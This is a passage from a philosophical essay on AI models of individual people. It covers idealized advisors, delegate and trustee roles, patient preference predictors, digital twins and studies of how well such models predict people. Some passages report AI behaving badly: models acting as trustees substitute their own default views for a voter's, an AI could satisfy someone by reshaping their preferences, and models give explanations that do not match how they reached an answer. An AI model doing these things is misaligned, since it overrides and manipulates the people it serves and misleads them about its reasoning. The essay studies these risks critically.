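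Their model of individuals is more relevant to Ana. It treats human decisions as *predictive pattern completion*, in which the brain continues a pattern from memory and the current situation, much as a language model continues a text. What counts as appropriate also varies with the setting, so people act differently with family than at work. On this picture, Ana may be sincerely devout at her grandmother's table and sincerely ambitious at rehearsal, with no deeper ranking that explains both. The equation *p*(*R*) = *π* would still have solutions, but none would correctly describe her.

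This is an attractive account of someone who has postponed the same decision for three years. An AI that accepted it would stop asking which Ana was real, and might help her keep her promises to the people in both parts of her life for as long as she could. It would be less useful once the orchestra demanded an answer, because she can't follow both patterns. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness can also support bad arrangements. They cite research showing that unrewarding tasks at work fall disproportionately on women, partly because others ask women more often and women agree more often. The woman raised to serve her family also behaves appropriately by her family's standards.

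## When an AI's model of a person speaks for that person

Suppose an AI has studied Ana for years, settled on one account of what she values, and recommends that she enter a convent. The recommendation might be Ana's own judgment, developed further than she could develop it herself, or it might be the judgment of a new evaluator that knows a great deal about her. Political theorists have a similar dispute about whether representatives should follow the wishes of the people they represent or decide what is good for them.

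### Delegates and trustees

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes delegates, who follow the preferences their constituents express, from trustees, who follow their own understanding of the best thing to do. Edmund Burke, the best-known defender of trustees, told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, explains that Burke thought of interests as objective and impersonal. On that view, a representative could work out what was in Bristol's interest even if the people of Bristol disagreed.

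Ana-Plus is neither Ana's delegate nor Burke's kind of trustee, because she may recommend something Ana says she doesn't want but must base her judgment on what Ana cares about. She would have a trustee's freedom to overrule Ana and a delegate's authority to speak in Ana's name. An AI that models Ana-Plus accurately would pass on the wishes of a constituent who has never existed. If the model is inaccurate, the recommendation partly reflects the AI's own leanings, and the AI is acting as a trustee whether or not anyone appointed it.

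An experiment by Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, suggests that this could easily happen. They had a language model write biographies of a hundred imaginary American voters, and then had four models vote on policies on each voter's behalf. As a delegate, a model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well a yes and a no would serve the voter, and a formula combined the scores. In one version, the total for each option was

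*U*(*α*) = Σ *α*ᵗ*u*ₜ

where *u*ₜ is the score for one of six successive five-year periods and *α*, between 0 and 1, determines how much the later periods count. The vote went to the option with the higher total. The researchers also asked each model which side it favoured when it had no voter in mind.

On contested policies, such as raising immigration or the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet's votes matched its own default 57% of the time when it acted as a delegate and 72% when it acted as a trustee that gave heavy weight to the long term. The shift was largest for Republican voters. Across the models, votes cast for them matched the model's default 19% of the time under delegates and nearly 62% under trustees.

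Trustees also generally moved towards expert opinion on topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, and a better-informed voter might well do the same. Better information is a less convincing explanation for the contested policies, where there was no expert consensus to move towards. The voters were imaginary, so nobody could ask them whether they accepted the trustee's reasoning. Developers have since replaced all four models. Fulay and colleagues asked the trustee what would serve a voter, not what that voter would want if better informed, so a model of Ana-Plus might do better. But it would still have to go beyond what Ana has said, and could rely on its own defaults to do so.

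### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Doctors and families face a practical version of this problem when a patient can't make decisions. Under the standard of substituted judgment, a surrogate, often a relative, should decide as the patient would have. This matters most when no treatment is clearly best, for example when one offers a longer life and another a more comfortable one. But relatives often wrongly predict what patients would want, and many find the responsibility very stressful.

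Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want in various situations, then use correlations between their answers and their demographic characteristics to predict what a particular patient would have chosen. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would not respect the patient's autonomy, because it would be based on what similar people want rather than on the patient's own values.

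In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a personalized alternative that they first proposed in 2024. Developers would further train a language model on material from or about the patient, such as emails, health records and answers to interview questions. The model could also give reasons for its predictions. For example, it might cite an email in which John told a friend, whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive like that. The family could then weigh the email against everything else they knew about John. Other researchers built an early prototype with somewhat different methods, and it did about as well as human surrogates typically do.

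Researchers disagree about whether using the patient's own data answers the autonomy objection. Starke and Jox, who also helped build that prototype, argued that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the personal reasons behind their preferences, which people learn through shared experience and by knowing the patient's story. Earp and colleagues reply that a family can respect Grandpa's wish to refuse treatment in a coma without knowing exactly why he wanted that. This reply works well when the wish clearly covers the situation, but less well when someone has to extend it to a new case. For example, John's email doesn't settle whether he would accept a month on a ventilator with a fair chance of speaking again, and the answer may depend on what he found so terrible about the stroke.

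Starke and Jox also worry that a personalized model may default to views common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that depends on how developers train the model, and they want to build one to test whether it occurs. That seems reasonable, though the trustee experiment suggests that the tests should focus on questions that go beyond what the patient said. A family might not notice this failure, since a model can produce a plausible reason for almost any prediction.

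Other critics object to the data, for example because people present a curated version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues answer that people may also do this when they discuss future care with a doctor, and that patients should choose in advance which sources a model may use. Marco Annoni makes the more basic objection that the authority of substituted judgment doesn't come from respect for autonomy. Earp and colleagues keep the standard view that a surrogate respects patients by following the values they held when they could last decide for themselves. If Annoni is right, an accurate predictor might still be useful, but not because it respects the patient's autonomy.

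Relatives may also find it hard to go against a machine's direct answer. Earp and colleagues would make the tool optional, counsel families on how to use it, and leave relatives and doctors responsible for the decision. An anonymous reviewer of their article thought relatives might feel obliged to use even an optional tool. Earp and colleagues accept that this could happen and recommend starting with small, closely monitored trials.

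### Wishes the person never had

A patient preference predictor estimates what the patient wanted, or would have said if asked. An ideal advisor has to say what someone would want after changes they have never undergone. Researchers can test a predictor, at least roughly, by asking healthy people about imagined illnesses and comparing their answers with its predictions. They can't test an ideal advisor this way because there is no fully informed version of the person to ask.

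A predictive model of a person and her idealized advisor can also disagree. Suppose Ana has often told friends that she would rather die than lose the use of her hands, and an accident then leaves her unconscious and facing permanent paralysis. A model trained on her messages would probably predict that she would refuse treatment. Ana-Plus, her fully informed, idealized self, might foresee that within three years Ana would be teaching, newly in love and glad to be alive, and so might want the doctors to treat her. Doctors who followed Ana-Plus might be doing the right thing, but they would not be making the decision Ana would have made.

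Earp and colleagues would also correct some of the patient's choices, so the contrast isn't absolute. Answering a question from Schwan, another commentator, they say the predictor should look for treatments that fit a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen something else. For example, if a morbid fear of needles would have made someone refuse an injection, the doctors shouldn't withhold it for that reason.

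Few people would object to setting aside the fear in the needle case, since most patients with such a fear would be glad of it. Ana's remark about her hands is a harder case. A doctor could treat it as a fear of disability or as an expression of what she values most. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that her behaviour alone can't settle which it is. A predictor becomes more like an ideal advisor as it makes more corrections.

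### An advisor for someone who keeps changing

A predictor for an unconscious patient can aim at the values the patient had when they last made decisions, but an advisor that someone uses for years has no such fixed target. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. The advisor would keep two models, one of the user as they are and one of the person they aspire to be, and would give the advice that seemed likely to bring the user closer to being that person. If a host offered meat to a user who aspires to be a strict vegetarian, the advisor would suggest declining it.

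But suppose the user replies that this isn't who they want to be. The advisor may have misunderstood them from the start, they may have changed their values, or they may still hold the old values and be making an excuse because living up to them is hard. An advisor that "chases the horizon", in Lang's phrase, accepts whatever the user now professes, including the excuses. One that "drops anchor" holds the user to the values they started with, even after they have outgrown them.

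Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of weakness of will, in which a person has a dominant outlook that they endorse on reflection and a subordinate one that sometimes moves them to act. The advisor would side with the dominant outlook by default, but it couldn't always do so, because a new value may begin in the subordinate one. For example, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong, and an advisor loyal to his considered judgment would have told him to turn Jim in.

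Lang's remedy is for the advisor and the user to reason together, and each must give the other reasons. The advisor can ask for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly explained. The user only has to show that their values have really changed, not that the new ones are better. The advisor can decline to update its models, but it can't veto what the user does. If the evidence is unclear, it leaves its models unchanged and waits.

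Suppose Ana has told such an advisor for two years that she hopes to enter the order, and now says she has lost interest. The advisor could point out that she said the same before each of her last two visits and changed her mind afterwards. If she answers that she stopped believing in God over the winter, it should probably accept the change. If she answers only that rehearsals are going well, it might keep the old aspiration in its model and ask her again in a month.

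This gives Ana much more say than a verdict from Ana-Plus would, but it doesn't remove the other evaluator. Lang accepts that the advisor can't be neutral about how values change, and that users can't be allowed to revise its theory of how they do. If they could, the advisor might approve a revision that undermined the theory it had used to approve it. The developer's theory of genuine change therefore shapes every conversation. Lang suggests, for instance, that a feeling of having betrayed one's integrity is some evidence of weakness of will, but someone who has sincerely left a faith may feel that way for years. Ana can argue with the advisor about herself, but not about the rules it uses to judge her answers, whereas she can argue with a friend about the friend's views on when she is making excuses.

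Matthieu Queloz objects to personalized advisors in general because they try to predict something the person has to decide. Lang replies that the objection applies only to an advisor that dictates what people should do or aspire to, and agrees that AI shouldn't relieve people of the burden of deciding. This seems right in Ana's case. Two years of conversation may not settle whether she should choose the convent or the orchestra, and an advisor that recognized this would help her more than one that guessed confidently.

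*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar moral advisor that would rely more on the record of what a person has written and done. In its example, Alex cares about family but has taken a demanding job. From Alex's calendar and emails, the advisor infers that career has become more important to Alex relative to family over the past year, and it shows Alex the evidence. It also explains which factors it relied on and how confident it is, and Alex can accept or reject the conclusion. That choice is important because Alex might care about family as much as ever and be working long hours to support them, which a calendar wouldn't show.

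Giubilini and colleagues recognize that such advice could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A committed environmentalist who learns how far they have fallen short of their ideals might give up those ideals, and the advisor would then be correct when it next described them as someone with other priorities.

### Twins and stand-ins

Companies and researchers often call personalized models "digital twins". Engineers use the term for a simulation of a physical system, such as a turbine, that updates continuously from sensor data. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) argues that the label doesn't suit models of people on any of three readings. The weakest reading requires only that a twin produce things the person might plausibly have said. A stronger reading also requires access to the memories and experiences that made the person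 who they are, and consistent behaviour at work, at home and among friends. The strongest adds conscious experience resembling the person's own.

Annoni and colleagues conclude that current models fail even the first test, but their evidence is limited. It comes mainly from an experiment with a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and Lang cites the same experiment as showing that readers could not reliably tell the model's answers from Dennett's. Annoni and colleagues also object that a trained model stays fixed while the person goes on changing. Developers can partly address this by letting the model look up recent documents, but they would still have to decide which version of the person it should represent when the documents conflict.

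Their point about reasons matters more for Ana. A model might correctly predict that the philosopher Derek Parfit enjoyed photography because many people with his background do, when he actually enjoyed it because of his trips to Venice. A model might also recommend the convent to Ana because devout women whose grandmothers raised them tend to be happy there. That is a fact about those women and may not hold for Ana. Critics made this complaint about Rid and Wendler's predictor, and it still applies to a personalized model that uses Ana's emails mainly to work out which group she belongs to.

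Annoni and colleagues worry that calling a model a "twin" suggests it can speak for someone, for example by testifying in court on behalf of the dead, when it only analyses patterns in data. They consider other names, such as "role-playing systems". The label may well mislead people, but even a perfect resemblance wouldn't give a model authority to speak for the person. If Ana had an identical twin, the twin couldn't accept the orchestra seat for her. Ana-Plus also has to differ from Ana, because otherwise she would have nothing to tell Ana.

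Some technologists would go further and have a personal model act as the user, answering messages, screening out scams and taking on work in the user's name. They hope that a model that shares its user's values will have no conflict of interest with the user. But many of people's desires are about themselves. If Ana wants to play the solo herself, an exact copy of her would want to play it itself rather than help Ana play it. The builder would have to change the copy's values so that it wanted things for Ana. And users would want their models to do things better than they could, which again raises the question of how to idealize a person. Acting for someone is also riskier than advising them. Ana can ignore bad advice about the convent, but she would find it harder to take back an acceptance letter that her model had already sent to the prioress.

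### Preferences that form in the conversation

All these designs assume that the model can learn what Ana wants without changing it much. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that this is a mistake, because people partly form their preferences through the interactions meant to reveal them. Experiments have found, for example, that people often value an option more after choosing it, and that they favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. An AI that asks Ana about the convent every Sunday may encourage her to think of herself as someone about to enter one.

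Kanwal and Tran therefore include the person's preferences in the system that the AI influences:

(*x*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) ~ *P*(· | *x*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

In the formula, *x* is the state of the world, *θ* is the person's preferences, *b* is their beliefs, *a* is what the AI does, and *m* is how it presents information and options. The current values of all five affect the probabilities of the next state of the world, preferences and beliefs. An AI that aims only to satisfy Ana's preferences could therefore succeed by changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy.

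To prevent this, Kanwal and Tran would limit how an AI may change people. One limit, reflective endorsement, requires that people have at most slight regret about the path they took, judged by the preferences they end up with. That isn't enough on its own, since Ana might end up like Carlsmith's brainwashed convert to paperclips and endorse whatever the AI had made of her. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and how much conflict an AI may create between people's immediate wants and their deeper commitments. But the limit on conflict could favor talking Ana out of music, since that would leave her much less conflicted.

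Carroll and colleagues considered a stricter rule, which would allow an AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran point out that this rule would probably often prevent the AI from acting. They conclude that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should try to govern that influence instead of hoping to eliminate it.

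This makes Lang's remedy harder to carry out, because a conversation about whether Ana has changed may itself change her. Lang replies that advertisers, friends and relatives already influence people's values, and that an advisor with no influence would be useless. Both points are true, but advertisers don't usually keep a model of who Ana really is and update it with desires they have just helped to create. Lang proposes that the advisor influence people as little as possible unless they ask for more, which should reduce the problem but won't remove it.

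### What a person could accept

Defenders and critics of personalized models disagree about how much of a person a model can capture, but they could probably agree on some conditions for letting one act on a person's behalf. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Pitkin distinguished authorization and accountability from a representative's resemblance to the people represented and success in serving their interests. A model could resemble Ana closely and give her excellent advice even though she never authorized it to act for her.

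A person should authorize both the use of her data and what the model may do with it. Earp and colleagues want consent for each type of data, and would initially use their predictor only to support decisions. Fulay and colleagues think an AI that acts as a trustee should make this explicit to its users. Patients have to give their authorization before they lose the ability to decide. Ballantyne and Style suggest that a predictor could draft a patient's advance directive, which the patient would then correct and approve. This is probably the best answer to the autonomy objection, because the patient makes the decision and the model only helps write it down.

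The model should also give reasons that Ana can follow. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge describes a form of accountability in which representatives and constituents question each other to find out whether they still agree and whether their reasons have changed. Lang's proposal for reasoning together closely resembles this. The model's reasons have to be the ones that actually led to its recommendation, but Lang acknowledges that language models sometimes give after-the-fact explanations that don't match how they reached an answer.

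Finally, Ana must be able to reject the verdict without proving it wrong. An unconscious patient can't do this, so relatives and doctors need to be able to reject it on the patient's behalf. The drawback is that the woman who believes she exists to serve her family can reject advice that would have improved her life, and under these conditions the model can't overrule her.

A model that met these conditions would be more like a lawyer Ana had hired than like a second Ana. Its recommendation would become her judgment if she understood and adopted it. The conditions also limit how much more the modelled advisor can know than Ana does. She can follow an explanation about her tendons or the orchestra's finances, but probably not reasons that make sense only to someone who has spent thirty years in the convent and thirty in the orchestra. She could authorize a model of that advisor and remain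 free to ignore it, but she would have to accept or reject its advice without understanding the reasons for it.

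## What tests of AI models of individual people have shown

An AI model could meet every condition for acting on Ana's behalf and still be wrong about her. Researchers can partly check for this by having a model predict a person's answers to some questions and comparing the predictions with the person's actual answers. An ideal advisor has to do more than predict Ana's present answers, but a model that gets those wrong is a poor basis for working out what she would want if she knew more.

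### How much personal detail adds

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the most extensive test so far. They started with people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. To make each person's digital twin, they gave that person's answers to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, and told it to respond as the person would. Then 1,784 of these people and their twins took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers preregistered the studies, fixing the outcomes and basic performance measures in advance.

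The researchers scored accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the gap is a sixth of the scale and the accuracy is 0.833. They also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers across participants, which is high when people who answer higher than others have twins that also answer higher than other twins.

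| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Building twins from people's full set of answers instead of 14 demographic facts raised accuracy by only 0.002, which could easily be chance. The correlation improved more, though it was still low. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might give both a 3, while full twins might say 3 and 5. Each full twin is still a point off, but the two are now in the right order. Similarly, a full twin might correctly show that Ana is more drawn to religious life than another violist her age, but still misjudge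 how strongly, which an advisor would need to know to weigh the convent against music.

The twins' answers were also closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave when it wasn't simulating anyone (an average gap of 0.175) than to the real people's answers (0.252). Starke and Jox had worried that models of patients would fail in this way. Using other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much, and the highest correlation from any setup was 0.232.

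### What the 85% figure means

An earlier result looked much better. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and predicted the person's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a US survey of attitudes and behaviour. People often quote the result as 85% accuracy.

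The model's score of 85% is adjusted for people's inconsistency. The model matched 68.85% of participants' answers, while participants who retook the survey two weeks later matched 81.25% of their own, and dividing the first figure by the second gives about 0.85. The adjustment is reasonable, but it raises every method's score. Models that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71% on the same measure, and random guessing would score about 33%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) adds that the figure covers only questionnaires and set tasks. Nobody who knew the participants judged the models, and the study didn't follow participants as they changed.

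In a revised version of their paper, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. It matched 60.4% of people's answers when given only their demographics, 69.4% when given the interview, and 72.8% when given the interview and the person's other survey answers. People matched 79.5% of their own answers when asked again. With the combined data, the model's answers matched the person's more often (73%) than they matched its own generic answers (64%), the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found. So a current model with rich data about a person can do more than repeat its default answers, at least on these questions.

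The choice of questions probably explains part of the disagreement. In their interviews, participants directly answered about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, often quite different from anything their participants had already answered questions about. A model given Ana's comments about her faith can probably predict how often she prays, but predicting whether she would take a vow is harder.

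Predicting what people do may be harder still. In five economic games, in which people decided how much money to share or risk, Claude's predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 of the scale on average. That is about as far off as predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28), while people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Adding interviews and surveys to the demographics didn't help. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how this affects their behaviour when something is at stake. An interview with Ana, who has told the order three times that she will join, could mislead a model for this reason.

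Several other tests also found limited gains from personal data. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), interviews made digital twins' comments on advertising more like the person's own, but the improvement in predicted ratings could have been due to chance. Richer interviews led by an AI produced no better predictions than interviews with fixed questions. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), personal data raised the accuracy of predicted message ratings from about 30% to the low or mid 40s.

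Data about a person sometimes contain more information than a language model uses. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that showing language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney hardly improved the models' predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted up to 82% of the others. Better methods might therefore extract much more information from Ana's emails and diaries. But the neural network had examples of the same kind of choice it was predicting, while Ana has never before chosen between a convent and an orchestra.

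### Predicting patients' choices

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (*NEJM AI*, 2025) describes a patient preference predictor that Starke and Jox helped to build. It uses data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model was trained on demographics, another on data that health records are likely to contain, and a third, personalized model on richer information about the person's preferences. Mean accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models predicted participants' wishes better than the participants' partners did.

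That comparison is good evidence because the models and the partners predicted the same people's answers to the same question. Comparisons with other studies are rougher. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews how well surrogates predict wishes about treatment after cognitive impairment, and gives a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 reached about 70% when given a sample of each patient's other choices. An accuracy of 70% is about as good as a typical relative's, but it still means wrong predictions for nearly a third of people. On a yes-or-no question, always guessing the more common answer would be right at least half the time.

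The benchmark for human surrogates also relies on hypothetical illness. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, that all used imagined scenarios such as a coma after a stroke. If someone in a coma would want something different from what they had imagined, both the relative and the predictor could score perfectly on such a test and still be wrong about what that person would want.

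### Conversations with future selves

Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, tested whether talking to a simulated version of themselves changes what people want to do. They recruited 192 people in the United States, aged 18 to 28, who each described an important decision they were unsure about, framed as a choice between two options. Most of the decisions were about education, careers or where to live. Participants also described their values and hopes, and supplied a photograph and a voice recording. The system used these to create a talking portrait of the participant thirty years older, with the participant's voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the older self's memories of having chosen a particular option, and its replies in the conversation.

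The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. The control group thought about the decision in their usual way. One group met a future self who had chosen option A, another met one who had chosen option B, and another met both. The last group met both of these and a future self who had chosen option C, which the system devised from the person's stated goals. For example, someone deciding between medicine and engineering might meet a bioengineering professor. The conversations lasted about seven to ten minutes in total.

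| Future selves the person met | What the researchers counted | This group | Control group | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| B | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| A and B | Moved to either | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and C | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the conversations had no effect. The paper's abstract describes both effects of meeting a single future self as significant, but their *p* values are slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The groups were also small. The more than sevenfold difference for option C comes from 8 of 40 people in one group and 1 of 37 in another.

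Nobody suggested a new option to the control group, so its members would have had to think of one themselves. A fairer comparison would have been with people who read a one-line description of option C. Ana might like the idea of directing the choir at a convent school just as much if it came from a careers leaflet.

This is probably the closest existing thing to an advisor who has lived several lives, but unlike Ana-Plus, each future self "remembers" only one option. The participant has to compare them, as Ana would if she listened to members of the parliament. The memories are also fiction, generated by the language model from a questionnaire. The researchers told it to show how each choice could turn out well, so Ana would probably meet a contented nun and a contented violist. She already expects that she would come to love either life, so two happy accounts wouldn't help her choose between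 them, though they might still change her mind.

The researchers recorded people's intentions straight after the conversation but didn't check what they later did. People who changed their minds had weaker intentions to follow through. The groups who met future selves also did no better than the control group on measures of inner conflict about the decision, sense of agency, or connection to their future selves. So there is some evidence that the conversations influenced people's choices, but no evidence that they improved those choices.

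### No fully informed person to check against

All these tests score a model against answers that people gave, but Ana has never answered as a fully informed person. Suppose a model predicts that she would choose the convent if she really understood both lives, while Ana says she would choose the orchestra. The prediction may be wrong, or it may reflect something that Ana hasn't understood, but a fidelity test would count it as an error in both cases.

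These tests can penalize a model for doing what an ideal advisor should do. Peng and colleagues list "hyper-rationality" among the ways twins distort people, because the twins tended to know facts that the real people didn't and to choose the answers that better reasoning would favour. These differences would make a twin a less accurate copy of Ana, but Ana-Plus is supposed to know more and reason better than she does.

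Treating the twins as idealized people would be too generous, though. They also trusted others more than the real participants did, and were more accepting of algorithms that decide whom to hire. A developer could claim that people would hold these views if better informed, but the views could equally be the language model's own. Comparing them with what people say now can't settle which.

Earp and colleagues explain why asking people afterwards whether the advice was right doesn't work well, even for patients who recover. After recovering, patients may not say what they would have said before they fell ill, particularly if the illness or its treatment changed them. If someone has followed a model's advice, the advice itself may also have led them to approve of it, as with Carlsmith's converts to paperclips. Regret would be better evidence, since the person would have come to it despite the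 advice and everything that followed.

To measure how little people's later approval shows about the quality of advice, researchers could randomly recommend one of two evening classes to people who are undecided between them, then ask a year later whether the advice was good. If both groups were equally pleased, their approval would be no evidence that the model had picked the right class for anyone. The future-selves experiment gives some reason to expect this result, since people seemed to move towards whichever option their future self had chosen.

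### Predicting how a person's view will change

Researchers can also test small steps of idealization, because people learn things and change. Before Ana reads the orchestra's accounts, a model could predict how much she will want the job afterwards. The researchers would hide the prediction from her to avoid influencing her, then ask how much she wants the job once she has read the accounts. They could also give different people the same facts in different orders. If the order affected people's final views, a model that gave a single "informed" answer for each person would leave out that effect.

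Two studies from 2026 come close to the simpler version of this test. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their views again. The researchers then had six language models predict each person's second answer from that person's background, personality and first answer, along with the comments.

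Five of the six models showed no overall bias, but they often mispredicted individuals' views. Average errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The models predicted more frequent but smaller changes of view than people actually made, since people often kept their original view and sometimes changed it a lot. Adding demographic and personality information had no consistent effect on accuracy. All six models failed when they also had to predict a person's starting view.

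That last result matters for simulating Ana through thirty years in a convent, because her simulated view after each year would be the starting point for the next. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which a simulation with many rounds moves away from the realistic starting views it needs to stay accurate. They tested only one round, so they have inferred this risk but not measured it.

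Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, tested whether 12 language models could predict how people respond to one another's beliefs. In the data they used, 341 people rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw what others believed, and could then revise their rating. The changes the models predicted correlated only weakly with the changes people made. Eleven of the models moved towards the views of those around them more than the people did, though the difference was not always statistically significant. A simulated Ana with the same tendency would adopt the other sisters' outlook too readily, which would make the convent seem to suit her better than it did.

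These are fairly weak tests of what a good model of Ana could do. The models knew little about each participant, and Proma and colleagues used only openly available models, some of them very small. The participants also saw strangers' opinions or ratings rather than learning solid facts about their own options. A current model given a long interview with the person and their real starting view might do considerably better.

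A stronger test would follow people through a major change. Researchers could build models of people who are about to enter a religious order, predict what each person will care about in two years, and then ask them two years later. They could compare the models' predictions with those made by friends and by the novices themselves, and with a simple average for past novices. Earp and colleagues suggest a similar test for patients who are close to losing the ability to make decisions. Researchers would make predictions from data collected earlier and compare them with what patients say shortly before they lose that ability and, where possible, after they recover it.

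If a model did well on such a test, Ana would have good reason to listen to its forecast of how the convent would change her. The result still wouldn't show that what she would care about later should outrank what she cares about now. The people who entered the order might also differ from Ana in ways that affected how they changed. Each of them would have lived only one of the two lives, so nobody could check the model's prediction of how they would have felt in the other.
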